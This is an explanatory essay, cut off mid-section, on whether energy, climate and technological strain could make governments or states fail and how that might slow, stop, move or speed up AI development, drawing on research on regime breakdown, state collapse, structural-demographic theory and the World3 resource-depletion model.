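# Could political systems fail under energy, climate and technological strain, and what would that do to AI development?

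## What political failure means, and what AI development needs from states

Building artificial intelligence (AI) takes chip factories, power stations, investors and trained people, and all of them work inside political systems. Scarce energy, a changing climate and fast technological change put those systems under strain. If a government or a whole state failed under that strain, AI development might slow, stop, move to another country or even speed up. AI forecasters mostly set this possibility aside, and surveys usually ask AI researchers to predict dates for AI milestones assuming that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

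Writers on AI have known about the gap for some time. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI will come before long, and far more intelligent systems after it, "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, and listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. One such disaster, nuclear war, might set technology back enormously. On this view, AI research alone cannot rule out such events, so their likelihood has to be argued on other grounds. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) listed societal collapse among the "speed bumps" on the way to AI, and named political, economic, technological and natural disasters as its possible causes.

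How much a disruption matters depends on the timescale of the forecast. Chalmers used "before long" to mean "within centuries", and a claim of that kind could still be true after a collapse that delayed AI by forty years. The same collapse would be a derailment for a forecast that names a particular decade, because it would push a level of AI capability past the forecast date. Any disruption that adds time causes a delay, but most delays are too short to make a forecast miss its date.

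### Four levels of failure

People use "collapse" for events as different as a prime minister's resignation and the abandonment of cities. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

The mildest form of political failure is the fall of a government, in which leaders lose office while the constitution and the state's services continue. In Nepal in September 2025, youth-led protests against corruption left 77 people dead, according to IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026), and Prime Minister K P Sharma Oli resigned. His letter, quoted in Pandey's *What's next for Nepal after deadly protests force PM out?* (2025), appealed to a political solution under the constitution. The succession was a borderline case. According to International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025), the constitution bars former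 Supreme Court judges from public office, yet the president invoked exceptional powers to appoint a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as interim prime minister, and opponents challenged this in court. But Nepal still held an election on 5 March 2026, as the president had scheduled, and the winning party formed a government.

Regime change replaces the rules for choosing leaders, by revolution, coup or negotiated transition. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, define a regime as the rules that are essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. These rules can be informal. If a constitution provides for elections but a circle of officers picks the leader, the officers' practice is the regime. In Portugal, officers overthrew a decades-old dictatorship in 1974, and within a year the Portuguese were voting for an assembly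 to write a new constitution. The Portuguese state continued to exist throughout.

A failed state can no longer keep order, collect taxes or provide basic services over much of its territory, so a new government may have no working state to inherit. Political scientists disagree about where to draw the line. The most careful attempt, *Conceptualising state collapse* (Lambach, Johais and Bayer, 2015), covers only the most extreme cases. It counts a state as collapsed when it has had no meaningful capacity to make rules, control violence or raise taxes for at least six consecutive months. Some signs are enough on their own to show that one of these capacities is missing, such as security forces that cannot hold the whole capital. Weaker signs count only when two out of three are present. From 87 countries, the researchers identified 48 candidate periods and found 17 collapses between 1960 and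 2007, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

Somalia in 1991 is on their list. Armed rebellions broke central control there, and nearly two decades later Logan and Preble's *Fixing failed states* still described the country as having no central government to speak of. The Soviet Union in 1991 is not on the list, although it is commonly said to have collapsed, because by these criteria it had not lost any of the three capacities.

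Societal collapse is a large and lasting loss of population, or of social and economic complexity, beyond the loss of a government or state. The urban civilisation of the Indus Valley, in what is now Pakistan and north-western India, began around 3000 BC. It was in gradual decline by 1900 BC, and over the next two centuries its people left most of the cities. Archaeologists suspect drought and a decline in trade with Mesopotamia, among other causes. Nobody has deciphered the Indus script, so they can't check these explanations against a written account.

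### What goes wrong when the levels blur

Some levels of political failure are far more common than others. Djuve and colleagues identify more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other polities between 1789 and 2016, nearly all of which ended at some point. By comparison, 17 collapsed states in 47 years is a small number, even allowing for the different periods. A risk estimate that combines how often governments fall with the consequences of a collapse like Somalia's would be alarming but meaningless.

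Logan and Preble describe something close to this happening in official research. The State Failure Task Force, which worked under contract to the Central Intelligence Agency, found too few failed states for the statistical tests it wanted to run, so it widened the definition and got almost six times as many countries. Lambach and colleagues give the earlier count as 18 cases and report that the additions included revolutions, genocides, ethnic conflicts and contested changes of regime. Logan and Preble were arguing against sending troops and advisers to repair failed states, but their complaint about the counting holds whatever one thinks of that policy.

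Errors can also run the other way. In dictatorships, it is easy to mistake the leader for the regime. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime survived. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. By their estimate, treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. Counting only the changes that end in democracy overstates their survival by 100 per cent, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

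Specialists who agree on the definition can still differ nearly twofold in how many regimes they count. Over the same countries and years, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran's monarchy of 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and colleagues break it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, after which the shah ruled much more personally. Both choices are defensible, so a statement such as "regimes break down every so many years" means little unless the reader knows whose count it uses.

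People are probably more likely to underestimate the risk that political failure poses to AI than to overestimate it, because societal collapse is so rare and so remote from life in a rich country that they may dismiss the whole subject. A new regime in a country that makes advanced chips could stop exporting them while its ministries and tax system kept working. That would be a modest political failure, but it could harm AI companies elsewhere more than the complete failure of a state that supplies them with nothing.

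### Strain, capacity and fragility

Strain is pressure on a political system from outside its normal business. Energy strain comes from shortages of fuel and electricity or sudden rises in their prices, which raise the cost of transport and food and drain the budgets of governments that subsidise energy. Climate strain comes from drought, heat, floods and storms, which damage harvests, homes and infrastructure and can force people to move. Technological strain comes when new tools change work, public information or the means of attack faster than laws and institutions adapt. AI is one of those tools, so AI development may itself add to the strain.

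Two states under equal strain can fare very differently, partly because they differ in state capacity, which is the ability to raise money, enforce rules and deliver services. A government with money and working ministries can ration fuel, import grain or compensate people who lose their jobs, while one without them may only be able to send in the police. Capacity is also uneven within a state. Lambach and colleagues point out that a state may collect little tax and still have security forces good enough to keep it stable.

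Institutional fragility is the likelihood that a given strain will make a political system fail. It is harder to measure than capacity because it is fully visible only when the system breaks. Djuve and colleagues found three conditions that tend to come before a regime's end: low income, slow or negative growth, and a mixture of democratic and autocratic features. Full democracies and full autocracies both lasted longer than mixed regimes. Low income was linked especially to popular uprisings, while mixed regimes were prone to coups and to changes led by their own rulers. All three patterns were clearest between the First World War and the years just after the Cold War, so they may be a weaker guide to the present.

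The result on growth suggests how energy or climate strain could cause political damage, since a fuel shortage or a failed harvest can shrink an economy. It does not show that such strain causes political damage, because the researchers measured growth regardless of its cause, and a regime that is already failing can also weaken its economy.

Existing rankings of fragile states are of limited help here. The well-known indices include measures such as infant mortality, deforestation and national income, and Lambach and colleagues object that this builds possible causes of fragility into its definition. For example, if deforestation already lowers a state's score, a study that uses the index to test whether environmental damage weakens states is guaranteed to find some correlation.

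### What AI development needs from states

A few companies develop frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, and they spend very large sums on it. Above all, they need compute, the processing power for training and running AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. States make few of these things themselves, but they have some power over every input.

| Input | What AI developers use it for | What a state provides or protects | How the supply can end |
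|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Training and running models | Safety of factories; subsidies for new ones | Export bans, seizure, war damage |
| Electricity | Powering and cooling data centres | Grid rules and permits; sometimes the grid itself | Rationing, fuel shortage, grid failure |
| Capital | Paying for chips, buildings and staff years before they earn a return | A stable currency, enforceable contracts, some public money | Default, capital controls, a financial panic |
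| Skilled people | Designing chips and models, running data centres | Universities, research grants, visas | Emigration, conscription, closed borders |
| Trade routes | Moving chips, machine tools, materials and fuel | Ports, customs agreements, naval protection | Blockade, sanctions, closed straits |
| Law and security | Protecting property, staff and trade secrets | Courts, police, armed forces | Civil disorder, confiscation, a ban on the work |

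Law and security differ from the other inputs because a company has no good substitute for the state that supplies them. It can build its own power plant and hire its own guards, but it cannot easily create a court whose rulings bind its suppliers. For most other inputs, the state protects the supply or controls access to it, so a weak state can fail to protect the supply and a strong one can cut it off. Export bans and confiscation require considerable state capacity, so a regime change that leaves the state intact may threaten chip supplies more than a slide into disorder would.

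Losing some inputs also does harm faster than losing others. A data centre without electricity or back-up power stops immediately. One that can't get new chips can keep using the ones it has, and its owner falls behind only as rivals expand or the equipment wears out. Researchers may take months or years to leave a troubled country, but their knowledge goes with them. A short political crisis could therefore interrupt the power supply without doing lasting harm to research, while a long one could drive researchers away even if it barely affected the power supply.

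The effect of a state's failure on AI development depends as much on where it happens as on when. If many countries supply an input, political failure in one of them does little more than raise the input's price. Chips are the clearest exception, because the most advanced ones come largely from Taiwan.

### Four effects and two links

A failure that damages the inputs would most simply slow AI development, with the same research continuing on less compute, less money or fewer people. To stop it altogether, a failure would have to remove some input everywhere frontier work takes place, for long enough that companies could not rebuild the supply or find a way around it. If one country lost its laboratories, the work would more probably move, either because its researchers and investors went abroad or because competitors elsewhere took the lead. The world might then lose little time, even if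 that country never caught up.

Political instability could speed up AI development in at least two ways. A frightened government may spend heavily on AI for its army or its economy. And where a government has been holding AI back, its fall could remove an obstacle, because active prevention, which Chalmers counted among the defeaters, usually depends on a state that can enforce a prohibition.

The argument that strain will derail AI thus needs two links, one from strain to political failure and one from failure to AI, and each needs its own evidence. A drought that topples a government with no part in the AI industry is evidence only about the first link, and a state that lost its scientists after breaking up for unrelated reasons is evidence only about the second. The probabilities of the two links also multiply. To take invented figures, if a severe energy shock had a one in five chance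 of breaking up a certain state, and the breakup had a one in four chance of delaying AI by a decade, the shock would have only a one in twenty chance of causing that delay through political failure.

Strain can also affect AI development without causing political failure. If a fuel shortage raises a data centre's electricity bill in a stable country, the owner may postpone an expansion. That delay would not be evidence that political failure slows AI development.

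## Why past states failed

Droughts, epidemics and invasions have struck states for about five thousand years, and some states collapsed while others survived similar trouble. History is therefore the longest record available for testing the link between strain and political failure. The test is easy to get wrong, because a writer who starts with a famous collapse and looks for a drought near the right date will often find one, but the same drought may have hit a dozen lesser-known neighbours that survived.

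### The same strain, different outcomes

Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, collected crises of every severity from many regions and periods, so that their sample would not consist only of collapses. For each of 169 cases, they counted how many of 13 possible consequences followed, such as an uprising, a civil war, an assassination or mass deaths. Some societies suffered many of these at once, and a few suffered none that the sources record.

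Environmental stress did not distinguish the severe crises from the mild ones. China's Ming dynasty fell amid famine and epidemics during the Little Ice Age, a cold period lasting several centuries. But the Tang dynasty and Russia's Romanovs fell without any major environmental shock, and the Byzantine and Ottoman empires outlasted decades of famine and plague. The sample includes only crises, not droughts that passed without one, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a drought is to lead to a crisis.

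Comparing different periods of one state avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between societies. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, faced serious droughts and famines in both halves of its rule. In the first half, officials fed the hungry from state granaries, and no major unrest followed. By the nineteenth century, corruption and neglect had weakened the granaries, and farmers had less land per person. Hoyer and colleagues judge that these later shocks were not very different from the earlier ones, but this time rebellions multiplied, and the dynasty fell in 1911.

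An empire can also survive the deaths of a large part of its population. The drought of the 1590s was by far the worst in Ottoman history, and between the 1580s and the 1630s parts of the empire lost half their population or more to famine, violence and disease. The Ottoman state still managed to put down the rebellions in Anatolia. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this partly to irrigation works and systems for distributing resources, which the Ottomans maintained until conditions improved, and partly to the deaths themselves, which relieved the pressure on land and food.

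In Byzantium, the effect of a shortage depended heavily on how the rulers responded. *A Collapse of the Eastern Mediterranean?* (Preiser-Kapeller, 2015) draws on natural climate records from several regions to reject some researchers' proposal that a change of climate caused the collapse of the whole eastern Mediterranean in the eleventh century. It also describes two very different food crises. In the winter of 927 to 928, the ground froze for 120 days, and a terrible famine followed. Emperor Romanos I handed out aid, and in 934 he ordered large landowners who had exploited the famine to buy up smallholdings to return the land for the price they had paid. In the 1070s, a minister set up a monopoly over the grain trade at Rhaidestos, an important market in Thrace. The historian Michael Attaleiates wrote that this turned plenty into shortage and set people against the emperor. Attaleiates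 was not neutral, since he also wrote of the minister's "evil designs", but his account illustrates how a government can cause a food crisis even without bad weather.

### Tainter's diminishing returns

The Qing had the means to cope with drought and then lost them. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation for such losses. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, armies and rules that all take labour, food or money to maintain. Easy, effective measures tend to come first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually, he argued, upkeep leaves so little in reserve that the society collapses under a drought or invasion it could once have survived.

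Tainter supported this with historical examples rather than measurements of complexity. One was the denarius, a Roman coin that lost much of its silver between the first and third centuries AD. He took this as a sign that the government was struggling to pay for a growing bureaucracy. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) point out in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* that his book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain, which could also explain the coin's loss of silver.

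Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a simulation. Their society has 400 members with random social ties, all of them labourers at first. The labourers harvest a resource whose yield is usually close to its maximum but occasionally drops sharply. Whenever output falls below what the society needs, one labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves, but they make the labourers they have ties to more productive. Total output is

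E = R × (L + C^φ)

where R is the yield, L is the number of labourers with no administrator, C is the number with at least one, and φ is slightly above 1 (1.05 in the main example).

The formula explains both the early success and the later trap. In a perfect year, when R is 1, 400 labourers without administrators produce 400 units, exactly what they need. A single administrator with ties to everyone else would raise output to about 538 units (399^1.05). Nobody has that many ties, so it takes several administrators to reach all the labourers. After that, each new administrator only reduces the number of labourers. Once there are 100 administrators, the remaining 300 members can produce at most 399 units, less than the 400 the society needs, even in a perfect year. The society then appoints another administrator at every step, which makes the shortage worse, until no labourers are left.

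More effective administrators (a higher φ) delayed the collapse. Letting members switch roles at random could prevent it for very long periods if at least one member switched per step on average, but lower rates of switching could bring it forward. Even when switching prevented collapse, slightly more than half the members were administrators and output was only about half of what the society needed.

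The simulation comes close to assuming its own result, because the simulated society cannot choose to dismiss administrators when it has too many. Schunck and colleagues defend this by citing Tainter's claim that past societies did not usually solve problems by simplifying. They also concede that there is little evidence on complexity and how it changes over time. Their work makes Tainter's reasoning precise enough to check, but it does not show that Rome or any other state fell this way.

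### Wages, elites and debt

The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed a different explanation, structural-demographic theory, in his work on revolutions in early modern states. Peter Turchin and others later developed it into a set of equations. The theory distinguishes pressures that build up over decades from triggers that set off a crisis, such as an assassination or a failed harvest. It concentrates on the pressures because triggers are very hard to predict.

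These pressures typically build up in the same order. A long period of peace lets the population grow until there is less land or work per person, and wages fall behind the growth of the economy. Employers and landowners gain what workers lose, so more people become rich or educated enough to expect a high position. The number of such positions hardly grows, and the disappointed candidates turn against those who hold them. Meanwhile, the state has more people to govern and defend, but its revenue does not keep up.

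Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine these pressures in a political stress index, Ψ:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Part of the index | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/w) × (U/N) × A | w is the wage divided by GDP per head; U/N is the share of the population living in cities; A is the share aged 20 to 29 |
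| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head; E is the number of people in the elite; sN is the number of government posts |
| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × (1 − T) | Y/G is national debt divided by GDP; T is the share of people who trust the state |

Multiplying the parts reflects the idea that each pressure makes the others worse. Suppose relative wages fall by a fifth, which raises the first part by a quarter, and the second part rises by a fifth. Suppose also that debt grows from 60 to 75 per cent of GDP and distrust of the state from 40 to 50 per cent, so the third part rises from 0.24 to 0.375. None of these inputs has changed by more than a quarter, but the index has risen to about 2.3 times its earlier level (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.56).

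Because the index multiplies its parts, halving any one of them halves the whole, which gives governments some hope. Oddly, a state with no debt scores zero even if its people are hungry and its elite is bitter, so the index is better suited to following one country over time than to ranking countries by risk.

The formula has no separate term for energy or climate shocks. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the index leaves out influences from abroad, such as a spike in world food prices. Such a shock can act as a trigger, or it can raise the index indirectly by lowering wages or adding to debt. The index measures institutional fragility rather than energy, climate or technological strain.

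The theory's fullest test on a single collapse is *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). China's population grew fourfold under the Qing, while the number of elite positions stagnated. A man who had repeatedly failed the examination for high office led the Taiping Rebellion of 1851 to 1864, in which more than 20 million people died. Orlandi and colleagues conclude that neither natural disasters nor foreign attacks could have brought the dynasty down alone, but both set off crises once internal pressures were high.

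One reason for caution is that researchers had to choose new measures for the Qing. They used farmland per head to measure popular hardship and examination pass rates to measure competition within the elite, while studies of the modern United States use wages and estimates of elite numbers. These choices are sensible, but a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks when researchers can pick the measures for each case after they know how it ended.

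### Whether states weaken with age

Tainter and Goldstone both describe damage that accumulates, so if either is right, older states should tend to be more fragile than younger ones. According to the chapter *Theories and Models*, the essayist Nassim Taleb holds the opposite view, that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, reports that an earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires found no effect of age, with an empire as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

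In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied many more cases, with 324 premodern states from the past five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study death rates, to calculate what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. The risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries of a state's existence and then levelled off.

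The rise in risk is more informative than the levelling off. If states had differed only in their initial strength, the weak ones would have ended early and the average risk among the survivors would have fallen with age. It rose instead, so at least some states must have become more fragile over time. The levelling off after two centuries is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the most fragile states had already ended. The curve also doesn't identify the cause. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that exploit the population, a list broad enough to fit the theories of Tainter, Goldstone and several of their critics.

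The dates come from the Mortality of States dataset, which Luke Kemp assembled from surveys of empires and other historical sources. Many are rough, though errors of a few decades probably matter little for a trend that spans two centuries. Kemp left out 30 polities, including the Maya, Minoan Crete, Easter Island and the Indus Valley civilisation, either because their dates were too uncertain or because they may not have been states. These famous cases therefore can't explain the pattern in the dataset.

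How the dataset defines the end of a state matters more. One version follows historians' usual periods, so Rome's change from republic to empire can count as the end of a state. A stricter version requires a loss of independence for more than 25 years. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the dataset, warns users that it does not separate disastrous collapses from changes of ruling elite or simple losses of sovereignty. Many of its entries would therefore count as regime changes or conquests, and some of the people who lived through them may have noticed little change. The study is good evidence that premodern states became easier to replace as they aged, but much weaker evidence about societal collapse.

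Coding decisions like these can reverse a result. A 2019 article in *Nature* argued that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. It used Seshat, a large databank of past societies that also supplied some of Kemp's entries. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes how critics found that most of the relevant data were missing and that the researchers had recorded the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. When the critics used only the observed data, the result reversed, and the journal retracted the article in 2021.

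Kemp attributes state failure to inequality. In his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that small elites captured past states, took a growing share of their wealth and left them brittle, and that more democratic societies tend to last longer. He calls a large, exploitative hierarchy a "Goliath". In the metaphor, as Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* describes it, the features that make such a state look strong, including autocracy and complexity, hide its weaknesses.

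*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) uses a game-theoretic model to show how a state could be least stable when its leader is most powerful. In the model, several factions repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or rebel. Those that cooperate pool their resources and divide them according to power, and since resources bring more power, inequality grows. A faction that rebels gives up some resources but gains power. A lone rebellion usually does little harm, but each one leaves the remaining cooperators worse off. Once enough factions are close to rebelling, a single rebellion can set off all the others. Lawson and Oak found the same pattern under many variations of the rules, but they did not fit the model to data, and they chose their historical examples for their resemblance to it.

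Kemp's claim about democracy has some independent support from Mesoamerica. Hoyer and colleagues report that, among 26 settlements there, those with more public spaces and other signs of shared government stayed at their height for longer. His claim about inequality is harder to check with his own dataset. In 2024 Kemp still hoped to add details such as why states ended, so at that point the dataset could show when states fell but not whether inequality brought them down.

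### Forecasting instability in modern states

Researchers studying recent decades can compare almost every country, including those that stayed stable. The State Failure Task Force, which had widened its definition of failure to get enough cases, later became the Political Instability Task Force. Its best-known model appeared in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone and several colleagues. They compared countries where a civil war or a democratic breakdown began between 1955 and 2003 with countries that stayed stable. Using information from two years before each event, the model distinguished the two groups with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

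Goldstone and his colleagues' model of political instability used only four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in several neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type had by far the most weight. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy in which politics had split into hostile factions, while full democracies and full autocracies were much safer. Infant mortality was the only predictor that reflected living standards, and the model included no environmental variable. Goldstone and his colleagues concluded that political institutions predicted instability better than economic conditions, demography or geography.

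Drought and poverty could still contribute to instability indirectly. A long drought could raise infant mortality or sharpen a conflict between factions, and the added risk would then appear in the model under those factors instead of drought. Factional hostility may also sometimes be an early stage of instability rather than a cause of it.

Warnings from a model with 80 per cent accuracy are still unreliable, because crises are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that crises are about to begin in 4 out of 160 countries, and that a model classifies 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable countries correctly. It will flag about 3 of the 4 unstable countries, but also about 31 stable ones.

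Like Djuve and colleagues, *Cliophysics* (2010) found that mixed regimes were shorter-lived. Most regimes in its data changed in some way within their first five years. A state can go through many short-lived regimes, so this is consistent with the finding that premodern states grew more fragile over two centuries.

It is uncertain how far the older record applies to rich industrial states. Over 90 per cent of people in Qing China were outside the elite, and most of them were farmers, so a failed harvest could take away both their food and their income. A rich state can import grain and borrow the money to pay for it. But its cities depend on electricity and fuel deliveries that premodern cities never needed, so the older record can't show what happens when those supplies stop. Scheffer, quoted by Washington State University, thinks that unfairness and scarcity "may still drive discontent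 and violence", which is plausible but goes beyond his data.

Researchers have recently begun to calculate the political stress index for modern European countries, including Britain, Poland and, up to 2023, France. Others are training language models to recognise the phases of crisis described by structural-demographic theory in historical texts. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works devoted mainly to the theory, of which 16 applied it to cases and only two set out to test it.

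In one of those two, Turchin and Korotayev checked Turchin's 2010 forecast of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. They found that demonstrations and riots had both increased. They counted these because revolutions and major government crises are too rare in mature Western democracies for statistical analysis. More protest may well signal rising pressure, but people in a stable democracy can protest for years without bringing down the government, let alone the state.

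## The argument from resource depletion

Historically, states have mostly failed one at a time, but according to the argument from resource depletion, industrial society could fail almost everywhere at once, because every country draws on the same finite stock of fuels and metals. The best-known version rests on World3, a computer model that Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 1972 in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. A recent recalibration of the model puts the start of a collapse between 2024 and 2030, which would upset most AI forecasts if it were right.

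### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 treats the world as a single country. It tracks population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution, and links them through feedback loops. Two loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build still more factories. Other loops slow growth. For example, the death rate rises when the population outgrows the food supply.

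Resources slow growth through the cost of extraction. Companies tend to use the richest deposits first, so each further tonne takes more machinery to get out of the ground, and that machinery can't make anything else. WorldDynamics, a modern software version of the model, gives the equation for industrial output. In simpler notation it is

O = K × (1 − f) × u / v

where K is industrial capital, f is the share of it that goes into obtaining resources, u is the share of capacity in use, and v is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output.

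Some invented figures show how this leads to a collapse. Suppose a society has 300 units of capital and needs 3 units for each unit of yearly output. It loses 20 units of capital a year to wear and reinvests a quarter of its output. When extraction takes 5 per cent of the capital, the rest produces 95 units of output, investment is almost 24, and capital grows. At 20 per cent, output is 80 and investment only replaces what wears out. Above that share, capital shrinks, while poorer deposits keep increasing the share that extraction takes.

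In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how the world works, industry collapses in this way before 2100. Farming follows, because it depends on fertiliser and fuel. Population rises for a while longer, because a young population keeps growing even after families get smaller. It then falls as food and health care run short.

Meadows and her colleagues assumed, generously in their view, that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. But if use grows by 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts only about 60 years, and doubling it adds only about 16 more. When they doubled the supply in their model, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Further runs added recycling, strict pollution control, higher crop yields and perfect birth control, and growth still ended before 2100.

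The World3 model leaves out governments, national boundaries, migration, "political processes", wars and epidemics, so it cannot represent an oil war or a rationing scheme. A later scenario avoids decline because people choose small families and limit industrial output, but the model does not include the laws or elections that these changes might require.

World3 also has no market prices. As Herrington (2021) recounts in *Update to limits to growth*, the economists Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected in the 1970s that scarcity would raise prices, which would lead people to use less and companies to find substitutes. Defenders of the model reply that even its most optimistic assumptions about technology don't prevent a decline unless people's priorities change too. This only partly meets the objection, because in the 1972 runs better technology arrives in 1975, a date the modellers set,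 rather than in response to a resource becoming expensive.

### Fitting the model to the data

Herrington compared a 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. A scenario counted as a best fit for a variable if it came closest to the data and was within 20 per cent of the actual level and 50 per cent of the actual rate of change. Tied scenarios all counted as best fits, and two variables had no best fit.

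| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome in the model | Best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus deliberate limits on family size and output | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

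Growth stops within a decade or so of 2020 in both of the best-fitting scenarios, but only one of them ends in collapse. The margins between scenarios were also thin. The technology scenario fit the human welfare data best because its rate of change was off by 40 per cent, which was within the allowed limit, while the next closest scenarios were off by 62 and 67 per cent. Herrington warns that a few more years of data could change such results.

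*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer program to fit the model to the past 50 years of data. The program varied 35 parameters, kept the changes that brought the model closer to the data, and repeated this until the fit stopped improving. The paper measured fit by the typical gap between model and data, as a fraction of the data's average, so zero would be a perfect match. Recalibration improved the weighted score across eight variables from 0.332 for business as usual to 0.272, but resource depletion still caused the collapse.

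The improvement was uneven. The score for industrial output improved from 0.81 to 0.47, but the score for resources, the variable behind the collapse, worsened slightly from 0.70 to 0.76. Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116.

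The program's estimate of the resource stock, which strongly affects the date of the collapse, depended on its starting value. When the program started from the original figure, it settled slightly below it. When it started from double that figure, it settled between the two and fit the data slightly better. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had already noted that World3's assumptions about resources and pollution are hard to check against the available data. World3's resources were also mostly metals, according to OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.NR Resource Utilization*, but Herrington and Nebel's group both used fossil fuels as a stand-in in their tests.

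Even a much better fit would be weak evidence for a coming collapse, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2020. Someone who expects growth to continue indefinitely also expects the rise in population and output that World3 gets right, so that rise can't favour one view over the other. Researchers have also disagreed about which scenario the world is following. In comparisons published between 2008 and 2014, Graham Turner found that business as usual fit best. Herrington found that two other scenarios did, and Nebel and colleagues placed the data between the two business-as-usual scenarios.

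Meadows and her colleagues wrote that their model is valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would change their behaviour in a decline. Nebel's group also trust the links between variables in their version only for the "rising edge" of the curves.

### Missed dates

Checking a forecast whose date has arrived tests a model better than checking how well its curve fits the data. In the 1972 standard run, industrial output per person began to fall between 2010 and 2020. A PelicanWeb commentary sympathetic to the model concedes that the projected time of this downturn has passed.

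The recalibrated model has also missed a date. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, entered Nebel's parameters into the same program and got the same slump in industrial output, by 2025 at the latest. The slump did not happen, and world motor vehicle production, which Warm used as a proxy for industry, reached a second peak in 2025. Warm blamed the pandemic for distorting the earlier data and raised the initial resource stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, which postponed the downturn. Vehicle production so far fits three different figures for the stock, and Warm expects to need data from 2026 to 2028 to choose between them. If changing one uncertain number can postpone the downturn after a missed date, the model's next date deserves little confidence.

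Forecasts of peak oil, the point after which world oil production permanently declines, have a similar record. In the early 2000s, Richard Heinberg's *The Party's Over* described the peak as imminent. Production later rose, largely because American companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracking. Warm reports two nearly equal peaks in crude oil production, in November 2018 and August 2025, and thinks the final peak has probably come. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 makes this harder to judge, because war, like depletion, can sharply reduce production.

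Warm's estimate of the total stock of fossil fuels relies on Hubbert linearisation. For each year, the analyst divides that year's production by cumulative production to date, plots the ratio against cumulative production, and extends the line until the ratio reaches zero. Cumulative production at that point is the estimated total. A new source such as shale bends the line upwards, so the method works only if no more such sources appear.

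Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* that nobody can realistically set World3's thousands of parameters. Their model has only four equations, for population, renewable resources, non-renewable resources and stored goods. Any population that reaches a stable level in this model has completely used up its non-renewable resources, and it survives if it can draw enough from renewable ones without exhausting them. Permanent environmental damage leads to collapse, but where nature can recover, even late action often prevents extinction. Depletion alone therefore does not cause collapse in their model, and the outcome depends on what replaces the lost resources.

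### Energy return on investment

Energy is a special case among resources, because it takes energy to get more of it. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy used to obtain it. The share left over for everything else is

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Net share | Energy produced to supply 100 units to society |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
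| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

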